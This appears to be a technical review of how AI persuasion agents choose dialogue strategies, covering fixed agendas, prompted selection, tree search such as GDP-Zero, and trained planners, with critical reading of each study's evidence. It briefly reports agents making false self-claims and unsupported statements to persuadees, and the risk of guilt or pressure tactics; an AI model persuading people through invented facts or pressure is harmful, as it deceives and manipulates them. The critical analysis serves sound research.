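Most of the randomised trials fixed one instruction for a whole conversation, but a working agent has to choose a strategy again after every reply. The simplest method is to set the order of strategies in advance. A designer can also ask a language model to choose, train a model to reason about the choice, or have the agent simulate how the conversation might continue after each choice. Simulation takes far more computing time than following a set order, and there is limited evidence that it persuades people better.

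### A fixed order

*Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes a donation chatbot called RAP (Response-Agenda Pushing) that follows a fixed order. After a greeting and two questions, it makes the same six appeals in the same order as the 2020 chatbot by Shi and colleagues, from credibility to personal story. It then asks for a donation and says goodbye. The researchers set this order by taking the most common dialogue act at each turn in PersuasionForGood, so it reflects what human persuaders usually did, whether or not it worked.

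RAP can respond to what the persuadee says and move the agenda forward in the same turn. A classifier detects whether the persuadee has asked a factual question or made a remark that deserves a response. RAP answers questions by retrieving the answer to a similar question from its training conversations, and it uses a general-purpose chatbot to respond to remarks. BART, a small language model fine-tuned on PersuasionForGood, then writes the next appeal.

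In one conversation, a persuadee said that many developing countries lack the systems to protect children. RAP agreed, mentioned the lack of support in war zones, and then made an emotion appeal. A version without the answering modules responded to the same remark by saying it would donate some of its own money.

The researchers randomly assigned 108 students to one of these two versions. The students rated RAP as more competent (3.00 versus 2.53 out of 5) but not significantly more persuasive (2.72 versus 2.63). Both versions used a series of persuasive strategies, so the experiment tested the value of answering people rather than that of the order of strategies.

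BART was also unreliable, producing the planned act only 62% of the time on test conversations. In *Controllable Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Generation through Prompting*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023) kept RAP's order but had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, write the text from plain instructions such as "The Persuader uses a logical appeal." Participants found this version more convincing (4.29 versus 3.77), but it did not significantly increase their stated intention to donate. In a separate test, raters judged that InstructGPT's replies matched the intended strategy 89% of the time, compared with 83% for the original human replies. Designers therefore no longer need labelled conversations to teach an agent how to carry out each strategy, but as Chen, Yu and colleagues point out, they still need rules or a model to choose the next one.

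A fixed order is practical for a charity or health agency because staff can read the whole policy, delete the personal story, or add a rule that the agent stops after a second refusal. But every departure from the order needs its own rule. Without one, a persuadee who offers money in the second turn could still hear six appeals before the agent asks for a donation.

### Asking the model to choose

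A designer can avoid writing all those rules by listing the strategies in the prompt and letting the model pick. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) do this in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*. Their prompt describes the ten PersuasionForGood strategies and adds a "none" option for greetings and routine replies. The model must choose one option for each reply, and the program sends the persuadee the reply without the strategy's name.

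The prompt also restricts some strategies. The model may tell a personal story only if it is true. It may say it is willing to help, but must not claim to have done something it hasn't. It must not invent facts, numbers, ratings or sources. These conditions are sensible, but the model has to apply them itself, so removing the personal-story strategy would be safer.

Other prompts make the model reason more before it chooses a strategy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two of them in *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models*. ProCoT has the model work out its objective before deciding what to do next. Ask-an-Expert prompts a model for expert advice, which the dialogue model can adopt or discard.

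Models tend to favor certain strategies when they choose for themselves. In Yu, Chen and Yu (2023), *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, ChatGPT strongly favored logical appeals in turns three to five and most often used emotion appeals after that. It also asked for donations earlier than an agent that planned ahead. These patterns, along with the failures that Nozue and colleagues saw in GPT-4o, suggest that listing more strategies in a prompt does not ensure varied or well-timed choices.

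### Training a model to reason about intent first

*Persuading across Diverse Domains* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) introduces PersuGPT, a model trained to work out what the persuadee wants or fears and then choose a strategy before it replies. The researchers needed many more examples than PersuasionForGood contains, so they had GPT-4 write them. GPT-4 invented 13,000 situations in about 35 fields, listed strategies for each and wrote over 75,000 conversations. It also wrote a short passage of private reasoning before each of the persuader's replies.

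In one example, the persuader's task is to convince Mike to install a home security system, and Mike asks whether such systems are expensive and complicated. The persuader first reasons privately that Mike is showing interest and plans to address cost and complexity by explaining the system's features. Its visible reply follows that plan.

The researchers fine-tuned Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on these conversations. The model then wrote two possible replies to the same message, and another model played the persuadee for several more turns after each. GPT-4 compared the two continuations at each turn, and the training program added up the results, giving earlier turns more weight. Further training made the model more likely to produce the winning reply. When human labellers judged 100 such pairs, they agreed with GPT-4 on 85.

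The table shows what each stage added. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which ChatGPT, as judge, preferred the model's reply to one that GPT-4 wrote using the same kind of reasoning.

| Model | Win rate | Human rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 without extra training | 20.1% | 2.35 |
| Fine-tuned on the conversations alone | 46.7% | 4.19 |
| Fine-tuned on conversations and reasoning | 47.8% | 4.22 |
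| PersuGPT, with simulated next turns as well | 60.4% | 4.35 |

Most of the improvement came from the conversations themselves. Simulating the next turns added more than the written reasoning, which added very little. GPT-4, which received no extra training, did better when prompted to reason about intent and strategy (4.17 versus 4.01), but ChatGPT did slightly worse (3.83 versus 3.91). Jin and colleagues suspect ChatGPT was not good enough at inferring intentions.

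The human raters judged replies to imaginary people, so the test did not measure whether anyone was persuaded. The model judge may also have favoured a certain style. As the researchers fine-tuned PersuGPT on more of PersuasionForGood, its replies became more like the human ones, but its win rate fell from 82.2% to 55.0%. Human raters saw only a small difference between the final version and the original human replies (3.57 versus 3.45).

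### The conversation as a Markov decision process

PersuGPT looks ahead during training. An agent can also look ahead during the conversation itself, but for that it needs a formal description of what it is choosing between. Researchers commonly use a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- The state *s* is the conversation so far, including the agent's earlier dialogue acts.
- The action *a* is the agent's next dialogue act.
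- The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state after the agent takes action *a* in state *s*.
- The reward *R*(*s*, *a*) measures how likely the conversation is to reach the desired outcome, such as a donation.
- The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This is a reasonable assumption here because the state includes the whole conversation. Unlike the version in DiPS, the wildfire program, this one has no hidden state and uses only the words of the conversation.

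The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

*R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + …

where *R*₀ is the reward now and *R*₁ is the reward one turn later. If γ is 0.9, success three turns from now counts for 0.9³, or about 73%, of what it would count for immediately.

The transition function is the difficult part, because nobody knows how a particular person will respond to an appeal. The agent also can't try every possibility. If it has seven acts to choose from and looks five turns ahead, it has to consider 7⁵, or 16,807, sequences of its own acts, and the persuadee could respond to each in countless ways.

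### How GDP-Zero searches

Yu and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. The search spends most of its simulations on the moves that look best so far, and some on moves it has hardly tried. Their program, GDP-Zero, needs no training. It prompts one language model to suggest acts, write the persuader's lines, play the persuadee and estimate how well the conversation is going.

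GDP-Zero chooses from seven acts: appeals to logic, emotion and credibility, a task-related inquiry, a request for a donation, a greeting, and "other". The researchers left out self-modelling and personal stories as unsuitable for a chatbot. But in their prompt's sample conversation, the persuader calls Save the Children "my charity" and mentions usually donating, so a model that imitates this persuader may still make false claims about itself.

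Each simulation has four stages.

**Selection.** The program starts at the current point in the real conversation and repeatedly takes the act with the highest score:

score(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √(Σ*N*) / (1 + *N*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the average result of earlier simulations that took act *a* at this point, and *N*(*a*) is the number of those simulations. Σ*N* is the total number of simulations across all the acts. *P*(*a*) is the prior, the model's initial estimate of how suitable the act is. The constant *c*, which the researchers set to 1, controls how much the program explores. The second term shrinks as the program tries an act more often, which makes the program more likely to try acts it has explored less.

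The formula in the paper's main text omits the prior, *P*(*a*). The omission appears accidental, because the algorithm in the appendix computes and stores the prior, and the *GDP-Zero* code multiplies the exploration term by it.

In the expansion step, when the program reaches a point it has not explored before, it prompts the model 15 times for the next act. It counts how often the model suggests each act, adds one to every count so that no act has a prior of zero, and converts the counts to probabilities. An act suggested ten times out of 15 gets a prior of 11/22, or 0.5, while one that is never suggested gets 1/22.

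To evaluate a point in the simulated conversation, the program adds the question "Would you be interested in donating to Save the Children?", which the real persuadee never sees, and samples the simulated persuadee's response ten times. A donation scores 1, a positive reaction 0.5, a neutral one 0, a negative one −0.5 and a refusal −1. The average score is the value of that point.

**Backpropagation.** The program passes the value back to every act that led to this point. It adds one to each act's visit count and updates the average:

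new *Q* = old *Q* + (*v* − old *Q*) / new *N*

where *v* is the value from the latest simulation. The code does not discount this value, so a donation after six more turns counts as much as one after two.

After the last simulation, the program chooses the act it visited most often from the current point. It uses visit counts because a high average could come from a single lucky simulation, while an act collects many visits only if it keeps scoring well. The program then sends the persuadee the line with the best average value among those it has already written for that act.

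### One simulation worked through

Suppose the program has made nine visits to three possible acts, and *c* is 1. The square root of nine is three, which gives these scores:

| Act | Visits | Average value | Prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility appeal | 5 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.30 + 0.5 × 3/6 = 0.55 |
| Emotion appeal | 3 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.40 + 0.3 × 3/4 = 0.625 |
| Request for a donation | 1 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.10 + 0.2 × 3/2 = 0.40 |

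The program selects the emotion appeal. The model writes an appeal, simulates the persuadee's response and then answers the donation question ten times. Suppose it gives four refusals, two negative reactions, two neutral ones and two positive ones. The value is (−4 − 1 + 0 + 1) / 10 = −0.4. This is the emotion appeal's fourth visit, so its average falls from 0.40 to 0.40 + (−0.4 − 0.40) / 4 = 0.20.

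The credibility appeal still has the most visits, so the agent would choose it if the search ended here. It also has the highest score, so any further search would simulate it next.

Without the prior, the scores before this simulation would have been 0.80, 1.15 and 1.60, and the program would have tried asking for a donation, the act with the worst average. Some planners work without a prior. For example, the standard method described in *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs with Semantic Space* (2025) uses only average values and visit counts, but it has a different exploration term.

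### Why the tree stores acts instead of sentences

The same appeal can prompt very different replies in conversation, whereas a move in Go always leads to the same position. Suppose the simulated persuadee answers a credibility appeal by saying they have just lost their job. If the program stored that reply as the only result of the appeal, every later simulation on that branch would concern an unemployed person, and the credibility appeal might look hopeless.

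GDP-Zero uses an open-loop search, which stores only the sequence of the agent's acts, such as "greeting, credibility appeal, emotion appeal". Each time it follows the same sequence, it generates new wording for the agent and a new reply from the simulated user. Once it has a set number of versions, usually three, it picks among them at random. The value of an act is then an average over several replies, so one strange reply affects it less.

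When Yu and colleagues had a model judge compare GDP-Zero's replies with the original human ones, GDP-Zero won 91.1% of the time. With fixed replies in the tree, it won 88.1% of the time, barely more than ChatGPT without any search (87.2%). With Codex, an older OpenAI model, the three rates were 45.5%, 39.2% and 38.1%.

Averaging also has a disadvantage. The tree groups keen and doubtful replies from the persuadee under the same sequence of acts, so it cannot record that a request for money suits a keen reply and a question suits a doubtful one. GDP-Zero partly makes up for this by starting a new search after each real reply.

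### What GDP-Zero achieved in 2023

The researchers first tested GDP-Zero on 154 turns from 20 PersuasionForGood conversations. For each turn, the April 2023 version of ChatGPT wrote one reply with planning and one without, then judged which was more persuasive.

| Simulations per reply | Time per reply | Win rate over plain ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 seconds | 50.7% |
| 10 | 36 seconds | 50.9% |
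| 20 | 75 seconds | 53.2% |
| 50 | 740 seconds | 59.3% |

Five simulations are too few to try each of the seven acts once, so it is unsurprising that they made no difference. The best result took more than 12 minutes per reply and is fairly weak evidence that planning helps. For one comparison at 50 simulations, the *GDP-Zero* code repository lists 91 wins, two draws and 61 losses. If planning made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time, and even that figure assumes that turns from the same conversation are independent.

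When both replies were identical, the judge chose the one listed first 95% of the time, so the researchers shuffled the order. The judge also tended to prefer longer replies.

The search was more efficient when untried acts started with an average value of 0.25 instead of 0, which raised the win rate at ten simulations to 57.8%. A starting value of 0.5 gave only 53.0%. The researchers used 0.25 to test GDP-Zero with people, who waited about 35 seconds for each reply.

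Crowdworkers talked with GDP-Zero, ChatGPT choosing its own acts, or RAP, which follows a fixed order. ChatGPT wrote the text in all three. The averages below are on a scale from 1 to 5, with 35 to 40 people per system.

| Statement about the chatbot | RAP's order | ChatGPT | GDP-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my intention to donate | 4.08 | 3.77 | 4.30 |
| It is convincing | 4.11 | 4.10 | 4.38 |
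| It is manipulative | 2.64 | 2.96 | 2.29 |

The lower rating for manipulation shows that a more persuasive agent need not seem pushier. GDP-Zero may have seemed less manipulative because it asked for donations less often than ChatGPT in the first five turns and more often later.

The evidence is less certain than the paper suggests. The paper reports the manipulation result as significant at the 1% level, but an ordinary t-test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.04 against ChatGPT and 0.26 against RAP. Of the 216 participants, 74 did not finish the survey. If GDP-Zero's long waits drove impatient people away, its ratings would be too high. The study also measured intentions to donate rather than payments. GDP-Zero's evaluation question has the same limitation because it rewards promises to donate, and many people in PersuasionForGood broke such promises.

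Planning seemed to help most with reluctant people. In the tests on recorded conversations, the judge preferred GDP-Zero's reply 70.6% of the time after a negative response from the persuadee and 59.3% of the time after a positive one. In one case, the persuadee said they did not like donating "just for promotion". ChatGPT's reply did not address this objection. GDP-Zero's reply addressed it by claiming that the donation would go directly to the charity's programmes rather than promotion, but nothing in the prompt supports that claim.

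### Searching through whole conversations

Wang, Zhang and colleagues proposed NRPA-GD, another method that needs no training. It simulates conversations to the end, finds the sequence of acts with the best result and makes those acts more likely in later simulations.

Each act has a weight, and acts with higher weights are more likely to be chosen. If an act with probability *P* appears in the best sequence, its weight rises by α(1 − *P*), where α is the step size. The weight of every other act falls by α times its own probability. With three equally likely acts and α set to 1, one update raises the chosen act's probability from 33% to about 58%. A successful conversation gets a reward of 1, minus 0.001 for each turn, which slightly biases the search toward shorter ones.

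The researchers report that NRPA-GD outperformed ChatGPT and specially trained planners even with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. But the method depends on simulated persuadees, and their errors can build up over more turns because it simulates whole conversations.

### Keeping the reasoning between turns

Since GDP-Zero, many models have begun to reason before they answer, and their developers train them to complete long tasks by calling tools such as search engines and reading the results. Chen, Lin and colleagues asked whether this training could also help in conversation. In their method, Tool-Mediated Interaction, the model speaks to the persuadee by calling a tool named "interact", and the persuadee's reply comes back as the tool's result. The model therefore handles the conversation as one long task. It also keeps its private reasoning from earlier turns, which the ordinary chat set-up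 in the experiment discarded.

The researchers tested the method with two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Each model tried to persuade 200 simulated characters, played by GPT-6-Luna, to give some of a $2 payment to Save the Children. The researchers ran every conversation three times.

| Average simulated donation | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat without reasoning | $0.63 | $0.66 |
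| Ordinary chat with reasoning | $0.68 | $0.67 |
| Tool-Mediated Interaction | $0.76 | $0.69 |

The gain for DeepSeek is about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so it may be due to chance. The gain for Qwen is clearer. Keeping the earlier reasoning does not explain it, because Qwen raised only $0.67 when it kept its reasoning in an ordinary chat. Presenting the conversation as tool use seems to have helped for some other reason.

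Differences in the opening requests probably explain the tool method's gain. For 88 of the 200 characters, Qwen mentioned an amount below $1 in its first message in at least one ordinary chat with reasoning, but never did so with the tool method. These characters gave $0.21 more on average with the tool method. That averages about $0.09 across all 200 characters, enough to account for the whole gain. Donations were almost the same where neither method mentioned a low amount. The pattern was similar for DeepSeek.

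This result partly reflects the rules of the test. Each conversation ended as soon as the character decided on a donation, so a persuader who opened with a small request could not make a larger one later. The researchers also did not randomise the opening amount. Still, before rebuilding the agent around tool calls, a designer could try a much simpler change, such as telling the model not to suggest an amount in its first message.

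In the donation task, the tool method also reduced reasoning per reply by 60% for Qwen and 82% for DeepSeek, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. When GDP-Zero runs ten simulations, it needs about 250 short outputs per reply for its priors and values alone. However, Chen, Lin and colleagues did not compare their method with a search, and no real people took part.

### When search is worth its cost

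Search is hard to justify for a short request in a live chat. A 35-second wait is awkward after a simple question and could be dangerous in a wildfire. Newer models would run the same search faster, but they also choose better strategies without it, so the gains over the ChatGPT of 2023 may not hold for them. A designer should first try a clear prompt with a short list of permitted strategies, and use the results as the baseline for judging any search.

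Search makes more sense when a poor choice now can do damage several turns later and the persuadee does not expect an immediate answer, as in an email exchange about a large gift. Yu and colleagues recommend it for tasks that need long-range planning and have no agreed set of correct moves to learn from. Search also requires a simulated persuadee that responds enough like real ones, and a designer has to test that separately. If the simulation is inaccurate, more searching may only find strategies that work better in the simulation.

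Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe DPDP, a planner that uses a trained policy in familiar situations and searches only when the conversation becomes complex or unfamiliar. The results from recorded conversations suggest that an objection might be a good trigger for searching.

Designers can also run the search before the agent talks to anyone. A charity could simulate thousands of conversations, look for sequences of strategies that work with many kinds of persuadee, and write down the best one for the agent to follow. Staff could remove false claims and undue pressure before testing the sequence on people, and the finished agent could reply without a long wait.

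## Learning which strategy to choose from past or simulated dialogues

A sequence of strategies written in advance can't suit every persuadee, and searching before each reply is slow. Designers can instead train a selector, a program that takes the conversation so far and picks the next strategy. Training may require thousands of conversations, but the finished selector makes each choice with one quick calculation. Its choices depend on the examples it learned from and on what its designers rewarded.

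### Copying human persuaders

The simplest selector imitates people. In supervised learning, a program learns from conversations with labelled strategies to predict the next label. This method needs labels but no reward.

In *Would You Like to Make a Donation?*, Song and Wang (2024) trained a strategy selector on the 300 labelled PersuasionForGood conversations. BERT, a small language model, converts the persuadee's latest reply and the earlier conversation into embeddings. The selector uses these embeddings and the turn number to calculate a probability for each strategy. It includes the turn number because persuaders use different strategies early and late in a conversation. On test conversations, the selector's first choice matched the human persuader's 46.4% of the time. When predicting every strategy in a turn, it was right 31.8% of the time.

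Finer labels make the task harder. In *Joint Semantic and Strategy Matching for Persuasive Dialogue*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2023) used 27 labels for the same collection, and their model predicted the exact set of labels in the next turn only 20.9% of the time. During training, the model also received information about whether each conversation had succeeded, so that it could later imitate the successful ones. This information barely improved its predictions of what people did, since accuracy without it was 20.8%. On 30,000 calls reminding people of overdue debts, the model was right 45.8% of the time, even with 83 labels, possibly because the experienced staff who made those calls have more regular habits than paid volunteers.

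A selector with low accuracy may still choose well because, as Song and Wang point out, several strategies may suit the same moment. But a selector that perfectly copied human choices would only be as good as the people it imitates, and the persuaders in PersuasionForGood were ordinary crowdworkers. It would also repeat their faults. In one sample conversation, a persuadee offers half of their payment, and the chatbot replies that $2 "would be so much more". One of the training sentences begins "I read an article yesterday", which is untrue when a chatbot says it.

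Song and Wang estimated their chatbot's persuasiveness with a program trained to predict donations from the persuader's words, instead of testing it on people. The program predicted an average donation of $0.23 for their chatbot and $0.20 for a version without the selector. These predictions are poor evidence that the selector raises more money, because the program's mean squared error on real conversations was 0.176, worse than the 0.166 from guessing the average donation every time.

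### A small planner for a frozen language model

An agent that only copies past dialogues can't discover a better strategy than the ones people used. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds practice in simulated conversations. Its planner, PPDPP, is a small language model that chooses a dialogue act and passes a matching instruction to ChatGPT, which writes the reply. Training changes only the planner, so a designer can add one to a commercial model without access to the model's internals.

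The planner first learns from human labels. It then practises with one copy of ChatGPT writing its lines and another playing the user. After each exchange, a third copy answers, ten times, a multiple-choice question about how close the conversation is to its goal, and the program converts the answers to numbers and averages them. If the average passes a threshold, the conversation ends and the planner receives the average as its reward. Otherwise the planner receives −0.1 and the conversation continues, for up to eight turns.

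Suppose a conversation succeeds in its fourth turn with a score of 1. The rewards add up to −0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 1, or 0.7. The training method, policy gradient, then makes all the acts in that conversation more likely in similar situations, including any that didn't help. So the method needs many conversations to separate useful acts from ones that merely accompanied success.

Deng and colleagues tested the planner on emotional support, tutoring in Italian and bargaining over second-hand goods. The table shows the share of simulated conversations that reached their goal.

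| Method | Emotional support | Tutoring | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with an ordinary prompt | 76.9% | 69.0% | 38.3% |
| Planner trained on human labels only | 73.1% | 79.7% | 66.5% |
| Planner trained in simulation only | 83.8% | 82.3% | 62.2% |
| Planner trained on both | 84.6% | 84.1% | 61.2% |

In emotional support, a planner that copied people's choice of strategy did worse than no planner. Labelled conversations helped more in tutoring, where every exercise was of the same kind. The labels added little once the planner had also been trained on simulated dialogues, which is encouraging for designers who can't afford to label conversations.

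The bargaining results show that the choice of reward matters. The planner played the buyer, and its reward depended on the price. Practice moved the average deal from 23% to 34% of the way from the seller's target price to the buyer's, counting failed negotiations as zero. But it also reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 66.5% to 61.2%, because sellers were less willing to accept harder bargains. A charity that rewarded its agent for the size of each gift might similarly lose small donors.

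Training and testing used the same kind of simulated user and the same model judge, so the planner may have learned strategies that work specifically on them. Human evaluation eases this concern somewhat, because annotators preferred PPDPP overall to each of three alternatives, although they found one of them more comforting in emotional support.

*METRO* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later included PPDPP in a donation test with 200 simulated persuadees. PPDPP succeeded with 73.0% of them, compared with 62.0% for an ordinary prompt. The rate fell to 64.5% when the planner had been trained for bargaining instead, so this kind of planner will probably need to be retrained for each new goal.

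### How Q-learning assigns credit

Q-learning estimates the value of each act separately. It learns the function *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect after taking act *a* at point *s* in the conversation and choosing well from then on. After each exchange it corrects the estimate:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the conversation after the persuadee's reply, and max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the value of the best act available next. The discount factor is again γ, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves.

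Suppose the agent asks whether a persuadee has ever given to a charity, and the current value of that question is 0.40. The question earns no reward, but the persuadee replies warmly, and the best next act has a value of 0.80. If γ is 0.9, the new estimate of the question's value is 0 + 0.9 × 0.80, or 0.72. If α is 0.5, the value rises halfway to that estimate, from 0.40 to 0.56. Over many conversations, these updates raise the values of the earlier acts that made a donation more likely.

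The method can go wrong when it searches for a maximum. If the program has never tried some act at this stage, its estimate for that act may be far too high, and the formula will select that estimate and carry the error back to earlier stages. A program that practises in simulation can correct the mistake by trying the act, but one that learns only from old records can't, so it needs an extra safeguard against overestimates.

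### DialogXpert scores a model's suggestions

*DialogXpert* (Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues, 2025) combines Q-learning with a language model's general knowledge. At each turn, a frozen model suggests four acts from a fixed list, and a small network estimates the value of each. The network's input includes the conversation and a running record of the user's emotions, which a language model infers from the user's replies. Another model acts as critic and sets the reward based on both progress and emotional fit.

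Limiting the choice to four acts saves time and rules out many unsuitable acts, but the network can't choose a good act that the language model fails to suggest.

DialogXpert succeeded in more than 97% of simulated conversations on bargaining, emotional support and tutoring, in under three turns on average, when the larger of two language models made the suggestions. Few people recover from a serious problem in two or three exchanges, so the simulated users may have been too easy to comfort. According to Rakib and colleagues, the selector picked at random half the time in the reported tests. If so, much of the success may come from the language model's suggestions rather than the learned values.

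### DiPS and the reluctant residents

DiPS, the wildfire program, learns only from past conversations, collected in an earlier exercise where people played the emergency operator and experimenters answered as residents by selecting prerecorded lines. To avoid overvaluing untried choices, DiPS uses implicit Q-learning, which adds a function *V*(*h*) for the value of the conversation so far and trains it only on recorded choices. Training penalizes *V* more for being below the value of a good choice than for being above the value of a poor one. *V* therefore settles near the value of the best recorded choices, and it replaces the maximum in the formula above.

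It is hard to learn from these records when to switch style, because each training conversation used one style throughout. The conversations for each style also involved only one resident character, so a style could get a high value because that character was easy to persuade. PersuasionForGood has the same confounding.

Zhang and colleagues compared DiPS with two simpler operators. One was the same language model without examples, and the other received relevant examples from all past conversations but had no selector. The table shows the share of residents who agreed to leave.

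| Operator | First simulation | People playing residents | Revised simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiPS | 63% | 79% | 92% |
| Model without examples | 81% | 74% | 88% |
| Model with examples from all conversations | 78% | 68% | 78% |

DiPS came last with simulated residents and first with people. However, the percentages for people are averages across nine characters, some of whom only two or three participants chose. In total, DiPS succeeded in 44 of 54 conversations and the model without examples in 42 of 54. This difference is far too small to show that the selector helped.

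After seeing these results, Zhang and colleagues gave the simulated residents firmer demands. Ross, for example, a van driver stranded with elderly passengers, now refused to agree without a definite transport plan. The researchers also gave DiPS fuller descriptions of each style, including the concerns of the residents it came from. DiPS then came first in simulation too, but they had changed both the test and the program, so this result does not independently confirm the result with people.

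The revised simulation is more useful for comparing ways of choosing a style. Picking one at random each turn succeeded 78% of the time, and keeping to a style that didn't suit the resident succeeded 51% of the time. Both did worse than the model without examples, which had no list of styles, so choosing styles poorly can be worse than having none to choose from.

Human operators in the earlier exercise persuaded Ross in 27 of 29 conversations, while the three automated operators together persuaded him in 9 of 18. The automated operators often sounded plausible but did not commit to anything concrete, such as sending a vehicle, so some of their failures had little to do with style. An agency would gain more by connecting its agent to the dispatch system than by improving the agent's tone.

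### Discovering strategies without labels

All these selectors choose from a list of strategies that someone wrote, and that list can omit useful ones. *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces LDPP, a method that learns strategies from unlabelled conversations instead. LDPP represents each strategy as a latent vector, which is a list of numbers with no name.

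To find these vectors, one part of the program compresses a persuader's sentence into a mixture of a small set of vectors. A language model then tries to reconstruct the sentence from that mixture and the preceding conversation. If the reconstruction is good, the mixture has captured something about what the persuader was doing. A planner then learns to predict the mixture from that conversation alone, before the sentence is written.

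The last stage trains the planner with offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded conversations instead of new ones. ChatGPT scores each recorded turn, and training gives more weight to turns that did better than expected. If a turn's value exceeds the expected value by *A*, its weight is proportional to *e* raised to the power *A*. A turn 0.5 above the expected value counts about 1.65 times as much as one that matched it, and a turn 0.5 below counts about 0.61 times as much.

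On the donation task, LDPP succeeded 79.5% of the time with a language model of 1.8 billion parameters, compared with 74.5% for PPDPP and 63.0% for the same small model with an ordinary prompt. Without the final stage, LDPP's success rate fell to 57.0%, so imitation again did worse than no planner, even though the strategies came directly from human conversations.

Strategies represented as combinations of numbers have no names, which is a serious drawback for a prosocial agent. A charity can delete "personal story" from a written list of strategies, but it can't easily tell which combination of numbers leads the agent to invent stories or make people feel guilty.

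### Rewriting past conversations

Offline learning also struggles when the records contain few good examples. In *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) created more by rewriting conversations that had gone badly. They gave a language model the whole conversation and asked it to suggest a better line at an earlier point, because it is easier to see what a persuader should have said after reading the persuadee's reply.

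Another model, trained on the original conversations, then writes what might have followed. Ordinary language models made the persuadees too agreeable, so the researchers sometimes used a version trained only on the least successful quarter of the conversations. A separate model estimates the donation. Adding the rewritten conversations made the dataset five times as large, and the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on it. This agent learns values for the individual pieces of text that make up its replies, rather than choosing from a list of strategies.

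The agent's reward was the size of the donation, up to $2. In a study with 15 people, the agent raised an average of $0.57 per conversation, compared with $0.52 for the next best agent, which had learned from conversations generated by GPT-3.5. Donations varied so widely (a standard deviation of $0.75) that a five-cent difference is very weak evidence that the new agent is better. With simulated persuadees, the averages were $0.85 and $0.64, a clearer advantage, but half of those persuadees were designed to be unfriendly or sceptical, and the new agent was best at handling sceptics.

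The approach also depends on how accurately a model simulates the rest of the conversation, since no real persuadee replied to the rewritten line. If the model wrongly simulates a persuadee welcoming an emotional story, the agent will learn to tell more such stories.

### Turning transcripts into readable advice

METRO extracts strategies from transcripts without training a planner. A language model labels each persuader's moves and uses the persuadee's replies to judge whether they worked. It then writes a general version of each successful move, such as giving specific, concrete information, and a warning to avoid each failed move in similar situations.

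The program then groups similar points from different conversations and builds a tree for each group. Each branch is a sequence of strategies that people used from that point on, such as donation information, then foot-in-the-door, then an emotion appeal. A branch gets a higher value if the conversations that followed it succeeded, adjusted for how often it occurred using the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of a success rate. At the usual 95% confidence level, a branch that worked two times out of two gets 0.34, while one that worked 40 times out of 50 gets 0.67.

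During a conversation, METRO finds the tree that best matches the current situation. A language model turns the tree's contents into one suggestion for the next reply and one for the longer term. The trees are readable, so staff could remove a branch that relies on guilt before the agent uses it.

In the donation test, METRO succeeded with 78.0% of 200 simulated persuadees and the next best method with 77.0%, a difference of two persuadees. With five human participants, METRO's success rate was 66.1% and PPDPP's was 63.3%. These results suggest that METRO can match trained planners with fewer resources, but not that it beats them.

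The confounding in PersuasionForGood also affects the trees, so a branch with donation instructions will look successful whether or not the instructions help. A cautious estimate reduces errors from small samples but doesn't correct for this confounding. Strategies taken from bargaining transcripts worked almost as well on the donation task (75.5%), so much of METRO's benefit may come from giving the model any sensible plan.

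### Rewarding each change in belief

A reward given only at the end of a dialogue gives little information about which turn helped. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore measured a simulated persuadee's attitude after every turn. In their method, PROBE-RPO, a frozen language model plays a persuadee who has a hidden reason for resisting, such as a dislike of pressure. The tasks include persuading a hospital doctor to adopt a new protocol and a research leader to repeat an experiment before publishing.

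After each reply, the program makes a temporary copy of the conversation and asks the persuadee model three yes-or-no questions. They ask whether the persuader understands its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether it feels more open to the proposal. The program reads the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" and then discards the copy, so the questions never affect the conversation. For each question, it subtracts the probability of "no" from that of "yes", which gives a score from −1 to 1. The average of the three scores is the belief *B*, and the reward for turn *t* is

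(*Bₜ* − *Bₜ*₋₁) / 2

In the research example, the persuader offers a 30-day plan with no forms or committees. The score for understanding rises from −0.98 to 0.99, persuasiveness from −1.00 to −0.64 and openness from −0.96 to 1.00. The average rise is 1.43, and the reward for the turn is half of that, about 0.72. If a turn makes the persuadee more resistant, the reward is negative. Prolonging the conversation can't increase the total reward, because the rewards for all the turns always add up to half the difference between the final and initial beliefs.

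The persuader also receives a reward at the end: 3 for full agreement, 1 for agreement with something left to check, −1 for no decision and −3 for refusal. A model judge adds or subtracts up to 2 points depending on the quality of the persuader's strategy. Liu and colleagues trained versions of a small model with different parts of this reward and tested each on 120 new scenarios.

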